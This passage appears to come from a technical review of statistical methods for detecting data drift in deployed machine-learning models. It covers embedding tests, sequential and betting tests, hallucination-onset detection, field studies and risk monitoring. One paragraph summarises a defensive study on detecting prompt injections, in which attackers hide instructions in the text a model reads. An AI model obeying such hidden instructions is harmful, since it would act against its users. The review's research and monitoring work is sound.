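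When the share of patients with a disease changed, the output-based test did clearly better than the embedding-based tests, because the classifier's outputs estimate the presence of that disease. The embedding-based tests did better when the scanner changed. With 250 mammography exams of four images each, the output-based test detected 25 per cent of the scanner changes, while tests on the last layer of each trained encoder detected at least 80 per cent. The output-based test also detected fewer than 5 per cent of the changes in the ratio of men to women among chest X-ray patients, though a pneumonia classifier may be working as intended if its outputs don't depend on a patient's sex.

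Roschewitz and colleagues run both tests and apply a Bonferroni correction to all the resulting p-values. They also keep the four images of each exam together when they shuffle the data to find the threshold, because images of the same patient are not independent.

An encoder with random weights performed worse than the trained ones on mammograms, although an untrained network had done best in the MMD tests of Rabanser and colleagues. This may be because noise and rotations alter basic pixel patterns, which random filters can preserve, while a change of scanner is subtler. Hidden layers also do not always add much. In an experiment on X-ray networks in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), softmax outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as softmax outputs combined with an autoencoder.

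### Repeated tests and a sequential test

Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, monitored the second-to-last layer of an image classifier over 120 batches of 16 images. They averaged the layer's values within each batch and measured the distance from this average to that of the training images, which gave one number per batch. From batch 60, images of another category replaced the original ones (fruit replaced animals in one stream), either at once or gradually over 21 batches.

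They compared two ways of testing this sequence of numbers. The repeated test compared the latest 20 batches with the 20 before them, each time with a Mann-Whitney test (a comparison of ranks) at the 5 per cent level. The sequential test tried every split of the history into "before" and "after", with thresholds that kept the false-alarm probability constant from step to step.

Across 15 pairs of categories, two distance measures and both kinds of drift, the repeated test raised 118 false alarms and the sequential test raised none. Both tests detected every change, but the sequential test was slower. It needed about 7 batches, or 112 images, to detect abrupt drift, compared with just under 6 batches for the repeated test. For gradual drift, it needed 18 to 20 batches, compared with 13 to 14.

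To weigh delay against false alarms, Ackerman and colleagues defined a loss function. In their main comparison, a false alarm costs 0.5 and so does a missed change. A correct alarm on the d-th batch after an abrupt change costs

0.5 · (1 − 2^(−(d−1)/2)).

The loss is 0 for an immediate alarm and 0.44 for an alarm on the seventh batch, which is almost as high as the loss for missing the change. It barely distinguishes a delay of 10 batches from one of 50, so an operator who cares about that difference would need another formula. For abrupt drift measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the repeated test had an average loss of 1.79 and the sequential test 0.44. Nearly all of the difference between the tests comes from false alarms.

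The two tests ran at different false-alarm rates, so the experiment cannot show how much delay controlling false alarms adds. The outline of the sequential test also gives a false-alarm probability of 0.05 per step. At that rate, about 83 per cent of the streams would have had a false alarm in the 35 batches tested before the change, so the thresholds in the experiment must have been much stricter.

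### Data depth

The distance from a batch average to the reference average works poorly if the embeddings form an irregular cloud. Data depth instead measures how central a point is within the cloud. The halfspace depth of a point is the smallest share of reference embeddings that any flat cut through the point leaves on one side. In one dimension, the median has a depth of about 0.5 and a value beyond all the others has a depth of 0. Projection depth is based on how far the point lies from the median, relative to the typical spread, in the direction where this ratio is largest.

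*Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2023) builds control charts from these depths. When the network assigns an input to a class, the chart computes the share of that class's reference embeddings that are no deeper than the new one. It signals if the share is at most 5 per cent. The embeddings need not be normally distributed, and the intended run length is 20 inputs.

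They tested the charts on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90 per cent accuracy and a hidden layer of 16 neurons. The drift consisted of 400 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, which the network had not learned to recognise. With 4,000 reference images per class, one version of projection depth signalled on 79 per cent of these images, but also on 31 per cent of ordinary test images instead of the intended 5 per cent. Across all depths and reference sizes, this false-signal rate was between 30 and 54 per cent.

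Misclassified images caused some of the excess, since the chart compares them with the wrong class. But even among correctly classified images the rate was at least 25 per cent. The reference sample probably explains much of this. For each class, Malinovskaya and colleagues used the 4,000 of 5,000 training images on which the network was most confident, which left out the least typical fifth. If every ordinary image resembling that fifth produced a signal, along with 5 per cent of the rest, the rate would be 24 per cent.

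A single signal from this chart is weak evidence of a change, but the frequency of signals is informative. In 20 images, one would expect about 6 signals before the change and 16 after it. Using the hidden layer instead of the output gave only a small advantage here. A chart of Mahalanobis distances between softmax outputs signalled on 33 per cent of ordinary images and 79 per cent of the new ones.

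### DriftLens and the distance between Gaussian summaries

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, present DriftLens, which summarises each window of embeddings by its mean μ_w and covariance Σ_w. It compares them with the reference mean μ_b and covariance Σ_b using the Fréchet distance between two normal distributions:

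‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2(Σ_bΣ_w)^(1/2)).

Tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. With one coordinate, the formula reduces to (μ_b − μ_w)² + (σ_b − σ_w)², so it responds to a change in spread as well as in the mean. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it requires no inverse covariance matrix, so badly estimated small variances cannot inflate it. However, coordinates with a large spread dominate it. A shift of half a standard deviation counts 100 times as much in a coordinate with standard deviation 10 as in one with standard deviation 1.

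DriftLens first reduces the embeddings to principal components, 150 in most of the experiments. To set the threshold, it draws 10,000 random windows from nominal data that the network did not train on, computes each window's distance from the reference, discards the largest 1 per cent, and takes the largest distance that remains. It also keeps a separate reference and threshold for each predicted label. When science and technology articles appeared in a stream of news about the world, business and sport, the distances rose most for the labels "World" and "Business" and hardly at all for "Sports". Per-label distances help an operator find the affected inputs, but each additional threshold adds another chance of a false alarm.

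On news articles, with windows of 500 embeddings from the language model BERT, DriftLens detected a new topic in 83 per cent of windows when the topic made up 5 per cent of the articles. An MMD test detected it in none of these windows, and in only 15 per cent of windows when the topic's share was 10 per cent. Part of this gap comes from calibration. The MMD test used a 5 per cent significance level but raised almost no false alarms, probably because Greco and colleagues gave every window without drift equal numbers of each class. This removed a source of random variation that the MMD threshold still allowed for.

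On posts from 20 online newsgroups, the rival tests failed in the opposite way, by raising false alarms. With windows of 1,000 posts, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised one every time. Its reference was training data, and a network can embed texts it trained on differently from new ones. DriftLens suffers less because its threshold comes from unseen data, but with BERT its false-alarm rate still rose from 8 to 16 per cent, against an intended 1 per cent, as windows grew from 250 to 1,000 posts. A small, constant difference between the calibration data and the nominal stream would produce this rise, because longer windows make such a difference easier to detect.

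### The same drift through different encoders

Greco and colleagues repeated several experiments with different networks, which isolates the effect of the encoder. In the table, a class the network had not learned makes up 10 per cent of each window. The BERT-type models and the vision transformer produce 768 numbers per input from their last hidden layer, while the older image network VGG16 produces 4,608 from its last convolutional layer.

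| New class | Network | Detected, windows of 500 | Detected, windows of 1,000 | False alarms, windows of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about recreation | BERT | 92% | 100% | 16% |
| Posts about recreation | DistilBERT | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Posts about recreation | RoBERTa | 34% | 53% | 1% |
| Photographs of the sea | Vision transformer | 35% | 50% | 0% |
| Photographs of the sea | VGG16 | 66% | 98% | 7% |
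| Photographs of trucks | Vision transformer | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Photographs of trucks | VGG16 | 12% | 70% | 0% |

BERT and RoBERTa classified the known newsgroup topics equally well, but RoBERTa's embeddings made the new topic much harder to detect. An encoder's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value for monitoring. Of the two image networks, one did better on the sea images and the other on the truck images, so neither is better in general.

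Large general-purpose encoders, often called foundation models, show similar differences. *HistoFID* (2026) measured the Fréchet distance between embeddings of tissue images from one institution and from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. It divided each distance by a floor for the same encoder so that encoders with different scales could be compared. The distance was 16 to 17 times the floor for three of the six encoders (CONCH, Phikon-v2 and Inception-v3) and 7 to 8 times for the other three (UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath), which are larger and learned from hundreds of millions to billions of image tiles.

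The larger encoders respond less to differences between laboratories. This helps diagnosis, because a change of stain should not alter the result, but it gives a monitor a weaker signal. A difference of seven times the floor is still easy to detect, so the weaker signal would matter mainly for subtler drift. The encoders were also not fully invariant. The Fréchet distance between original and rotated images was large even when a tile and its rotated copy had embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction.

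Foundation models can also be used at new sites without retraining. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) replaced an autoencoder with MedImageInsight, a general medical encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per image. The autoencoder had to be retrained at every hospital and failed to capture the variety of medical images. MedImageInsight works at another site without modification, although each site still needs its own nominal data to set a threshold.

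Song warns that an operator who tries several encoders or layers and keeps the one that reacts most strongly adds a second search to the search over time, and that the threshold has to account for both. A Bonferroni correction is enough if the operator chose the list of candidates beforehand. If the operator uses the monitored data to shorten the list, the calibration must repeat that selection in every simulated stream.

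### Prompts and updated language models

For language models, the inputs to monitor are users' prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures the difference between an original and a new set of prompts in 192 settings, and in another 72 settings based on random sampling. Besides distances between embeddings, it uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model that represents the old prompts predicts the new ones. The two kinds of measure can give different results, because prompts in an unfamiliar style may be hard to predict word by word even if their embeddings, which mostly reflect meaning, stay close to the old ones. The paper compares whole sets of prompts, so it does not give a detection delay.

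*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) uses "drift" to mean a change within a single prompt. Its method looks for prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. It fine-tunes one of four encoders (Sentence-BERT, Llama 3, Mistral or Qwen 2) on pairs of injected prompts and their clean counterparts, then embeds both versions of a prompt and measures the angle between the two vectors. A monitor on window means would work poorly for this task, because one injected prompt in a window of 500 moves the mean by only 1/500 of the distance between the two embeddings.

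Embeddings can also drift when the provider updates the encoder, even if the prompts stay the same. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines how this affects a safety classifier trained on the old embeddings to detect toxic text. It simulates updates by adding random noise, shifting all embeddings in one direction, or rotating them, and then rescales every vector to length 1. Noise that is small in each coordinate can be large overall. With 768 coordinates and a standard deviation of 0.02 in each, the noise has a typical length of 0.55, more than half the length of the embedding.

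A monitor that still used the old reference sample would probably raise an alarm after such an update, and the alarm would be useful even though the inputs had not changed. Re-embedding the stored reference inputs with the new encoder makes the monitor valid again but does not repair the classifier. After a pure rotation of the embeddings, for instance, the new reference sample would match the new stream, but the classifier would still be fitted to the old coordinates.

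### Detecting the onset of a hallucination

The same tests can monitor a language model's output instead of its input. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) treat the hidden states of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) as a reference sample and those of the response as a new batch. Their statistic counts the prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour in the combined set is also a prompt token. With 400 prompt tokens and 100 response tokens, random mixing would give an average count of 400 · 399/499, or about 320. If the response's hidden states lay in a separate region, the count would approach 400.

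The test was competitive with kernel and graph-based tests at identifying hallucinations and machine-written text. Its null distribution assumes that tokens are interchangeable, but neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Its result is therefore safer to use as a score for ranking responses than as an exact false-alarm probability. The test also compares a prompt with a whole response, so it does not locate where a hallucination begins.

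Itkin treats the onset of hallucination as a change-detection problem, with the first hallucinated token as the change point. The monitor uses 33 features per token, including text statistics, the generating model's log-probabilities, and scores for whether one text supports another. The test data contain 2,700 human-annotated responses, 943 of which have at least one hallucination. Itkin adjusted the thresholds so that each detector had the same average run length on correct text. The table gives the results for a run length of 100 tokens.

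| Detector | Average delay when it detects the onset | Onsets detected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The CUSUM version had the shortest delay on the onsets it detected, but it also missed the most onsets. If every miss counts as a delay until the end of the response, the detectors' average delays were 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from a better score for each token. Accumulating the scores over time shortened the delay by another 4.5 tokens.

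Lorden's formula gives a delay of only 1.3 tokens, because the features supply an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token. The recurrent network's score retained 0.78 nats per token, which raises the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin observed a longer delay, which is hard to predict because successive scores are correlated. The formula for independent scores underestimates it, while the usual correction for correlation gives 126 tokens, which is far too long.

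Tests on the mean are also weak for these features. The shift in the mean accounts for only about 0.40 nats, so correct and hallucinated text differ more in the spread of the features than in their mean. A CUSUM that used the change in covariance detected 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, but only for text from open-weight models. A Hotelling-type statistic on the network's 64-dimensional hidden state took 18.1 tokens, compared with 11.5 for the single learned score, because squaring deviations in many directions adds noise.

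These delays are long because the average hallucinated passage lasts only about 11 tokens. Under Itkin's model, only a third of passages last longer than that, so many alarms would come after the passage had ended. A run length of 100 tokens is also short when a response has about 120. At a constant false-alarm rate, roughly 70 per cent of correct responses would trigger an alarm. Cutting this to 1 per cent would require a run length of about 12,000 tokens and, by the logarithmic rule, about twice the delay. Itkin's recurrent network was also trained on labelled hallucinations, and a monitor for input drift usually has no such labels.

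### Sample sizes and false alarms over time

The number of inputs needed to detect drift depends strongly on what share of them has changed. If a fraction ε of the inputs comes from a new class, the overall mean moves by ε times the distance to that class. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as long, so halving the new class's share should require about four times as many inputs. The results of Greco and colleagues on news articles with BERT are roughly consistent with this. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected a 10 per cent share in 14 per cent of windows of 500 inputs, and a 5 per cent share in 24 per cent of windows of 2,000.

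Few of these experiments show how often an alarm would be false in continuous use, as the next table makes clear.

| Study | What the test judges | Control of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | One batch | 5% per batch |
| Roschewitz and colleagues | One batch | Correction across tests, but not over time |
| Malinovskaya and colleagues | One image | 5% per image intended, 30–54% measured |
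| Greco and colleagues | One window | 1% per window intended, 0–16% measured |
| Ackerman and colleagues | The whole history of batches | Constant probability per step |
| Itkin | Each new token, mostly with memory of earlier ones | Average run length set on correct text |

Judging each window separately also discards evidence from earlier windows. When 5 per cent of news articles were on a new topic, DriftLens with RoBERTa embeddings detected the drift in 9 per cent of windows of 500 articles. At that rate, an operator would wait about 11 windows, or 5,500 articles, for an alarm. With windows of 2,000 articles, it detected the same drift in 96 per cent of windows, so the wait would be about 2,100 articles. A CUSUM of the distances from the shorter windows could reduce the 5,500-article wait.

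## Evidence from deployed systems and from the model's errors

Nobody sets the change point in a deployed system, so an operator has to investigate an alarm to learn whether anything changed. Researchers have published few such investigations, but they have published more retrospective studies, which replay stored data in the order it arrived.

### Search queries on a design platform

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that ran for 18 months on the platform of Fiddler AI, a monitoring software company that employs most of the paper's authors. The monitor divides the reference embeddings into clusters with the k-means algorithm and records the share of embeddings in each. It then assigns new embeddings to the nearest cluster and compares the new shares with the old ones using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the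 average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the two sets of shares from their midpoint.

The paper compares six ways of embedding text on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews before describing the deployment. The Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI encoders responded well to drift on all three collections. The older Word2Vec responded poorly, and BERT did well on some collections and badly on others. Using more than about 10 clusters or 256 coordinates added little. The comparison measures only how strongly the divergence rises with drift, not the false-alarm rate or detection delay.

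In the one deployment described in detail, the monitor tracked what users typed into the search bar of an online design platform. The reference sample had 500,000 queries, each with an embedding of 384 numbers. The monitor then computed one divergence per day for 1.3 million queries over two and a half months. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from a single cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and the cause was a change in how the data pipeline handled them.

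The sample was large enough. At about 17,000 queries a day and with 10 clusters, an increase in one cluster's share from 10 to 15 per cent produces a divergence roughly 40 times the level expected from chance. Interpreting the rise was harder. Gupta and colleagues report that users wanted more than a number and an alert, so they added typical examples from each cluster, a list of its most distinctive words, and a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. The case shows that an embedding monitor can lead engineers to a real fault, but not how often the monitor raised false alarms or whether search results got worse.

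### Eight years of product reviews

In *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, a master's-style comparison from Delft University of Technology, Bruin (2025) asks whether embeddings give early warning of a decline.

Bruin trained a DeepFM network on the earliest part of 110,000 public Amazon fashion reviews and replayed the rest, from 2015 to 2023, in chronological order. The drift is therefore real, but the model was never deployed. Bruin's thesis nonetheless describes the data as the record of a deployed recommendation system.

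Bruin compared two families of metrics. Vector metrics, such as the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, measure how far new embeddings lie from a running average. Distribution metrics, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compare the spread of values in each coordinate. The model's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive review above a random negative one) stayed near 0.99 until 2020 and fell to about 0.6 by 2022. On average, vector metrics crossed the warning threshold of 0.25 about 87 days before the AUC began to fall, while distribution metrics crossed it 34 days after. The distribution metrics were steadier. Bruin writes that they also gave fewer false positives, but does not count the false positives in the thesis.

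The lead of 87 days is weak evidence that vector metrics are better detectors, because both families used the same threshold. In Bruin's simulations, drift at a quarter of its full strength raised the vector score to 0.72 of its scale and the distribution score to only 0.28. Vector metrics therefore cross a threshold of 0.25 much more easily, with or without harmful drift. A fair comparison would set each threshold to give the same average run length. The stream also contains essentially one long decline, so it can't show how often an early warning is followed by no decline.

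### Hospital records

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) has the advantage of studying a change with a roughly known date, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. Its radiographs come from 78,542 adult patients and span five years. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between them. They applied an MMD test to image embeddings combined with the classifier's outputs.

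The test detected the first wave of the pandemic, and later its end, both with a delay. It detected the end because both windows moved forward in time, so a return to normal also counted as a change. The classifier's AUC, averaged over its 14 findings, hardly changed. This shows that the classifier still ranked those findings well, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handled COVID-19, which was not one of them. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the researchers warn that drift can affect such software too.

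The researchers also changed the mix of patients artificially, with 4,000 images on each side of the comparison. The test detected a 5 per cent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but the increase had to reach 30 per cent for patients over 65 and 40 per cent for male patients. With 500 images, it detected no increase in male patients, even at 50 per cent, the largest tested. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 images. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged performance scores moved by less than 3 per cent while scores for individual diseases moved more, so an average can hide a decline that matters to one group of patients.

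A later study from the same region, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025), uses medical records instead of images, with data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Its label-free monitor detected shifts in demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests. Retraining the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm significantly improved performance during the pandemic. Here, unlike in the X-ray study, the inputs and the model's accuracy changed together.

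Other medical studies simulate the stream itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, for example, uses public collections to simulate 60 days with 100 images a day. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) finds only a few recent reports on monitors in operational use.

### How teams monitor

Reviews of practice find the same shortage outside medicine. Naveed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them industry material such as blogs and product documentation. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Software usually collects the data and sends the alerts, but people still do much of the work of configuring monitors and investigating and responding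 to alarms. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies, notes that teams often use data drift as a proxy for performance because they have no labels.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams choose what to monitor. Engineers often write rules based on individual judgment, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten per cent. They may record their reasons only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams cannot reuse them. Poorly chosen thresholds and repeated two-sample tests produce so many alerts that people start ignoring them.

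None of the field records above includes a false-alarm rate. To calculate one, an operator would need a long period in which the inputs certainly did not drift, and live systems rarely have one. Even if a daily test raises no alarm in 365 days, the operator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its average run length exceeds about 120 days, assuming alarms occur independently. Detection delay is just as hard to measure because the date of the change is usually unknown. The dates for COVID-19 and the altered search pipeline are known, but only approximately, because the virus spread gradually and Gupta and colleagues give only the week.

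### When drift does no harm

An alarm on the inputs is evidence that the inputs have changed, not that the model has got worse. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are younger and half are older, and a diagnostic model is wrong for 4 per cent of the younger patients and 12 per cent of the older ones. One coordinate of the embedding is −1 for younger patients and +1 for older ones.

| Situation | Share of older patients | Error, younger | Error, older | Overall error | Mean of the coordinate |
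|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal regime | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8.0% | 0 |
| More younger patients | 20% | 4% | 12% | 5.6% | −0.6 |
| More older patients | 80% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% | +0.6 |
| New diagnostic rule for older patients | 50% | 4% | 30% | 17.0% | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the mean moves by 0.6 standard deviations. R-CDT would detect both shifts equally fast, yet the error falls in one case and rises in the other. In the last row, the error more than doubles because of pure concept drift, which no monitor on the embeddings can detect.

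The error can also stay the same when the data shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two round clouds of points, one for each class, whose centres lie four standard deviations apart. One class's share falls from 70 to 30 per cent. A classifier that divides the plane halfway between the centres is wrong for 2.3 per cent of each class, so its overall error stays at 2.3 per cent despite this large shift.

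Moving an embedding in certain directions doesn't change the output of a classifier's final layer. Badea and colleagues used this fact to construct harmless drift in two chest X-ray networks. They moved all the embeddings along such a direction, which left every output unchanged up to rounding error. An MMD test on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six versions of this experiment, while the same test on the outputs raised none.

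Badea and colleagues also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The embedding test detected 97 per cent of these changes and the output test 52 per cent. They measured the harm from each change by the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Forecasts of harm based on the shift in the average predicted probability had a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always forecasting the average harm of the other changes. But forecasts based on signals from the embeddings did no better than that simple forecast.

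Outputs are not always the right thing to monitor. When Badea and colleagues instead measured harm by the loss of AUC, an embedding signal gave the best forecast, and the average predicted probability did worse than the simple forecast. The measure of harm therefore has to be chosen before the signal. The percentages may not hold in a hospital, because the images were altered in a controlled way and both networks fell short of the accuracy the researchers had originally required.

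### Testing the error directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas respond to the problem of harmless drift by testing the model's risk, its expected loss on new cases. With a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the risk is the error rate. Write R_S for the risk in the nominal regime, R_T for the risk in operation, and ε for the increase that the operator will accept. The hypotheses are

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

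H₁: R_T > R_S + ε.

A shift that lowers the error, or raises it by less than ε, belongs to H₀ and should cause no alarm. The method works in three steps:

1. Use labelled cases from the nominal regime to compute an upper confidence bound U on R_S.
2. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound L_t on R_T.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t exceeds U + ε.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid at one sample size chosen in advance. If an operator checks it after every label, it will eventually be wrong by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. If U and the sequence L_t each fail with probability at most 2.5 per cent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

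The method needs true labels for at least some cases, either immediately or after a delay. The loss must also be bounded, because a few very large losses could otherwise dominate the risk without having appeared in the sample. The distribution of the inputs may change during operation. If it keeps drifting, R_T is the running risk, the average risk of all cases so far.

In the clinic example, suppose the operator has 10,000 labelled nominal cases with an error rate of 8 per cent and accepts an increase of 2 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives U = 9.4 per cent, so L_t must exceed 11.4 per cent. After the new diagnostic rule raises the error rate to 17 per cent, a simple confidence sequence built from the same inequality needs about 3,100 labelled cases to reach that threshold. The inequality allows for the most variable losses possible, but errors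 that occur in 17 per cent of cases vary less. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore recommend bounds that adapt to the variance. Even the best possible test, designed with the new error rate known in advance, would need about 260 cases.

These figures assume that the error rises as soon as monitoring starts. If it rises after 10,000 nominal cases, the old results dilute the running risk, which does not even pass 11.4 per cent until about 6,000 cases later. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy similar to the e-detectors, in which a new test starts at every time point. This replaces the permanent guarantee with one on the average run length. For one false alarm per 5,000 labelled cases, Lorden's formula gives a smallest possible delay of roughly 610 cases in the example.

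*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem and shows that its detection delay shrinks as the increase in risk grows. A test on the model's error therefore reacts fastest to the changes that increase risk the most. Tests on the inputs don't have this property, because the size of a shift in the embeddings may not match the size of its effect on the error.

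### Betting against a limit on the risk

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk stays below a fixed limit r at every step. They assume that the true label arrives after each decision and that the loss z lies between 0 and 1. Theirs is another betting test, in which each case multiplies the gambler's capital by

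1 + λ(z − r).

The stake λ may depend on past cases but not on the current one. As long as the risk is at most r, this factor averages at most 1, so raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 again limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5 per cent.

With an error limit of 10 per cent and a stake of λ = 0.5, each wrong prediction multiplies the capital by 1.45 and each correct one by 0.95. If the model is wrong for 17 per cent of cases, the capital reaches 20 after about 145 labels. A larger stake does not always speed up detection. With λ = 2, the factors are 2.8 and 0.8, and the capital tends to shrink at this error rate even though the model exceeds the limit. Timans and colleagues adjust the stake as labels arrive. A late change can still take longer to detect, as in the betting tests on embeddings.

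Many models turn a score into a decision with a threshold, for example by flagging every image whose score exceeds 0.7. Timans and colleagues run one test for each candidate threshold and remove those whose risk has become too high. If no thresholds remain, adjusting the threshold no longer helps and the model needs an update. The 5 per cent guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

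### Finding the cause as well as the change

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two conformal tests based on betting. The first uses only the inputs. The second uses labels to measure how unusual each prediction error is compared with errors on a calibration set. When the first test indicates a shift in the inputs, the second gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs.

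Suppose half the calibration patients are younger and half older, and prediction errors above 0.3 occur for 2 per cent of the younger patients and 20 per cent of the older. An error of 0.3 then has a p-value of about 11 per cent. If 90 per cent of new patients are older, reweighting the calibration patients to match raises the p-value to about 18 per cent, because large errors are more common among older patients. The test thus adjusts for the new mix of patients instead of flagging it as a failure.

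Together, the results of the two tests suggest what changed. If only the input test reacts, the shift is probably mild enough for the model to handle. If only the labelled test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both react, the new inputs may lie too far from the calibration data for reweighting to work. In simulations averaged over 20 runs, WATCH raised no alarm when a population became somewhat younger. It raised alarms when the population became much older than the calibration population and when the relation between age and the outcome changed.

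Prinster and colleagues limit each bet so that one label can multiply the capital by at most 1.5. The capital therefore takes at least 12 labelled cases to reach 100, the threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent. They argue that conformal tests are usually faster than direct tests of the risk. But WATCH tests for any unexpected change in the errors, not specifically an increase, so a sufficiently surprising improvement could also raise an alarm. The guarantee also depends on correct weights, and a correction to the paper adds a key assumption missing from earlier versions of the theory.

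### Estimating errors without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues extend the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to systems that receive no labels in operation. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the input. This can be easier than predicting the label, for example when the deployed model fails mainly on one recognisable group of patients.

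Because the predicted errors are imprecise, the method uses them only to flag cases that probably have a large error. On labelled data from before deployment, it searches for a cut-off that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a chosen share, such as 20 per cent. After deployment, it counts the flagged cases, subtracts the false flags expected from the labelled data, and applies confidence bounds. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the original share of large errors plus a tolerance.

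Amoukou and colleagues tested the flags on four tabular data sets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They removed some groups from the training data and gradually brought them back in simulated operation. The second model always explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Even so, the flags caught between 40 and 90 per cent of the large errors. The share of false flags in operation was almost always below 25 per cent, though it sometimes reached 40 per cent.

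Missed errors make this test less sensitive. Suppose 10 per cent of nominal cases have a large error and the flags catch 40 per cent of them. If large errors become twice as common, correct flags make up only 8 per cent of cases. The test compares this with the original 10 per cent, so it would raise no alarm however much data arrived. Large errors would have to become at least 2.5 times as common to trigger an alarm. If the flags caught 90 per cent of large errors, an 11 per cent increase in their frequency would be enough, ignoring the tolerance and statistical uncertainty.

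The guarantee on false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged cases do not become more common on average than they were before deployment. A new scanner could violate this assumption if its images looked difficult to the second model but the first model handled them well. The method can also miss a real decline. The second model receives only inputs, so after the new diagnostic rule in the clinic example, it would predict the same errors as before. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) raises a related objection that many methods for estimating a model's error from unlabelled data assume the error is higher on new data than on training data, which leads to false alarms when a shift is harmless.

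| Method | Labels needed in operation | What causes an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Some, possibly delayed | Risk exceeds its nominal value by more than a tolerance |
| Timans and colleagues | One after each decision | Risk exceeds a fixed limit |
| Prinster and colleagues | One for each monitored case | Errors change in a way that the shift in inputs does not explain |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None, but labelled data from before deployment | Estimated share of large errors exceeds its nominal value by more than a tolerance |

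### The cost of waiting for labels

Tests that use labels can detect a rise in the model's errors, which is what an operator cares about, but often too late. If a hospital's specialists can check 20 cases a day, collecting the 610 labels in the earlier example takes a month. If each diagnosis also takes three months to confirm, the alarm comes four months after the change. A monitor that processes embeddings from 300 patients a day could detect a shift of half a standard deviation within a day, but it could not determine whether the shift was harmful.

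Labels can also be misleading. A bank learns whether a customer repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so its labels leave out the people its model rejected. A fixed sampling plan can also hide a rise in error. Suppose the clinic always has 50 younger and 50 older patients checked each month. If older patients come to make up 80 per cent of the real population, the checked sample will still show an error of 8 per cent, while the true error is 10.4 per cent. An alarm on the inputs is useful here because it alerts the operator to change the sample even though the measured error has not moved.

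The two kinds of test therefore work best in sequence. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* recommends using an alarm on the inputs to decide when to collect labels and re-evaluate the model. This reduces labeling while the inputs are stable. A small random sample of labels is still necessary when there is no alarm, because a change in the meaning of the inputs would never trigger one.

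### From an alarm to a decision

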